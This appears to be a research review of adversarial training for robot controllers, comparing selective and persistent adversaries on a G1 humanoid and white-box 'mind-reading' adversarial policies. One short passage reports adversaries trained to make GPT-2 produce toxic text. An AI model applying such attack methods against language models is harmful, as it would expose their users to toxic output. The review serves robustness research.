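Zhang, Cao and colleagues trained walking controllers against either persistent or selective attacks at four perturbation strengths. As the strength increased, the controllers trained against selective attacks lost less reward than those trained against persistent attacks, including in tests without perturbations. The controllers trained against persistent attacks lost more normal performance than the domain-randomized controller. These results support the prediction that persistent attacks make a policy over-cautious, but the paper shows them only in graphs, without stating the values.

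The comparison doesn't show whether the selective adversary preserved normal performance by timing its attacks well or by attacking less often. Attacking less often can be enough, as it was when Nakanishi and colleagues attacked during only part of HalfCheetah's data collection. Training a controller with the same number of attacks at random times would separate the two explanations.

As the penalty $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1, the adversary attacked less often and the whole-body controller's performance improved. From 0.1 to 10, attacks became so rare that performance declined. This shows that an intermediate number of attacks worked best. But the timing of the attacks changed along with their number, so varying the penalty doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of number either.

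### Slopes, stairs and a two-minute dance

On the real G1, the researchers compared selective adversarial training with domain randomization on five kinds of ground. They ran five groups of ten trials on each.

| Terrain | Domain randomization | Selective adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

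Averaged over the five terrains, success rose from 65.4% to 90.4%. This is an increase of 25 percentage points, or 38% in relative terms, close to the 40% in the paper's abstract. The gains on slopes and stairs are too large to blame on luck in individual trials. (The exact figures are puzzling, though. Fifty trials that each succeed or fail can only give an even percentage, and half the entries are odd.)

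The randomized controller often tripped on thin ridges where two kinds of terrain met, because the map often omitted them. The adversarially trained controller did better on them. Training with false heights in the map may have taught it to walk safely when the map is wrong, but the researchers didn't test a version whose adversary didn't alter the map.

The whole-body tracking test had the robot copy a 120-second dance. With the randomized controller, errors accumulated until the robot lost balance after 65 seconds. The adversarially trained controller finished the dance with 32% lower tracking error. The paper doesn't report how many times the robot attempted the dance.

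No adversary attacked the physical robot, so the hardware tests measure performance on difficult ground, not robustness to attack. The tests also did not include the controller trained against persistent attacks, so the evidence that training against selective attacks works better comes only from simulation.

### An adversary that reads the target's network

An attacker could also have privileged access to the network it is attacking. The attackers in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) had no such access and learned only from how their opponents behaved in simulated robot games. They reliably won after less than 3% of the training steps their victims had needed. Their movements also produced very different activity in the victims' networks than normal opponents did.

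Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, gave the attacker that internal activity as an input. They call the result a white-box adversarial policy. Their main experiment used a simulated football game between two players, each controlling a team of 11. They trained 20 target players and froze them, then trained four kinds of adversary against each:

- A black-box adversary received only the state of the game.
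- A second adversary also received the probabilities of the target's possible actions and its critic's estimate of the expected return.
- A third received the game state and the activity of the last layer before the target's action.
- A fourth received all of this information.

Every white-box adversary learned faster than the black-box one and ended with a better score. The two that read the target's internal activity did as well after 5 million steps as the black-box adversary did after 50 million.

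The four kinds of adversary faced the same targets with the same training budget, so this experiment isolates the effect of the added inputs on attack strength. The reason for the effect is less clear. The target's network computes its activity from the game state, which the black-box adversary also receives, so the activity adds no facts about the game. But it does reveal how the target will respond to that state.

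The activity may also have been a useful summary of the game. The target had trained for 50 million steps, and its last layer probably represented things that matter to any player, such as an open path to the goal. An adversary that reads this layer doesn't have to learn them from pixels. If this explains the improvement, the activity of some other trained player would help almost as much. The comparison of the four adversaries doesn't test this.

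The advantage was smaller in an attack on GPT-2, an early language model. White-box adversaries learned faster than black-box ones how to make it produce toxic text, but both were about equally effective by the end of training.

#### Training against a better-informed attacker

A stronger attacker should be a better training partner, but the evidence for this is weak. In an earlier workshop paper, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots against groups of three adversaries that altered their actions. They then tested the robots with 64 combinations of changed mass and friction. The average rewards were:

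| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 902 | 673 |
| Black-box adversaries | 914 | 645 |
| White-box adversaries | 1,019 | 716 |

White-box training did best on average on both robots, but only its advantage over black-box training on Hopper was clearly larger than chance would explain ($p = 0.009$). The other three comparisons had $p$-values between 0.085 and 0.111. The researchers trained 40 policies of each kind, and these averages include only the 20 with the best final performance.

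The later paper, *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, repeated the HalfCheetah experiment with a different learning algorithm, training 50 policies of each kind and keeping 25. White-box training again did better than training without an adversary. But Casper and colleagues found no sign that it improved on black-box training, and concluded that white-box access brought no benefit for this purpose.

This tests fairly directly whether the attacker's extra information helps in adversarial training, since the black-box and white-box adversaries differed only in what they received. But it covers one or two simple robots, and the final tests changed the physics without an attacker. Two policies could do equally well with unusual friction and still differ under attack.

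### The value of privileged information to the attacker

Zhang, Cao and colleagues didn't train an adversary without the privileged information, so their results don't show whether that information made the attacks stronger or the controllers more robust. Attacks can succeed without it, as the ANYmal adversary's did.

In principle, extra information can't weaken an adversary's best possible attack, just as it can't lower a policy's best achievable return. Withstanding newly trained adversaries that see the full state would therefore be stronger evidence of a controller's robustness than withstanding ones that see only the controller's sensor readings, provided that training found good attacks in both cases.

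Privileged information might be especially useful to an adversary that is penalized for each attack. Suppose one run in ten takes place on ice, and an attack gains the adversary an average of 8 points on ice and 0.5 on firm ground, before a 1-point penalty. An adversary that receives the friction value attacks only on ice and averages $0.1 \times (8 - 1) = 0.7$ points per run. An adversary that can't determine the friction does best by attacking in every run, but averages only $0.1 \times 8 + 0.9 \times 0.5 - 1 = 0.25$. The informed adversary scores higher with a tenth of the attacks, and the controller can practise normal walking on firm ground.

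If the controller can infer from its history that it is on ice before the attack begins, it can learn to walk carefully there and stride normally elsewhere. Otherwise, it has to use one gait for both surfaces, and it may learn to shuffle on firm ground even though the attacks come only on ice.

To measure these effects, researchers could train two G1 controllers, one against an adversary with privileged information and one against an adversary without it. Both adversaries would have the same limits and number of attacks. Researchers could then train new adversaries of both kinds against each controller. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, reports that white-box adversaries work with any kind of observation or action, so the same design could also test access to the controller's internal activity.
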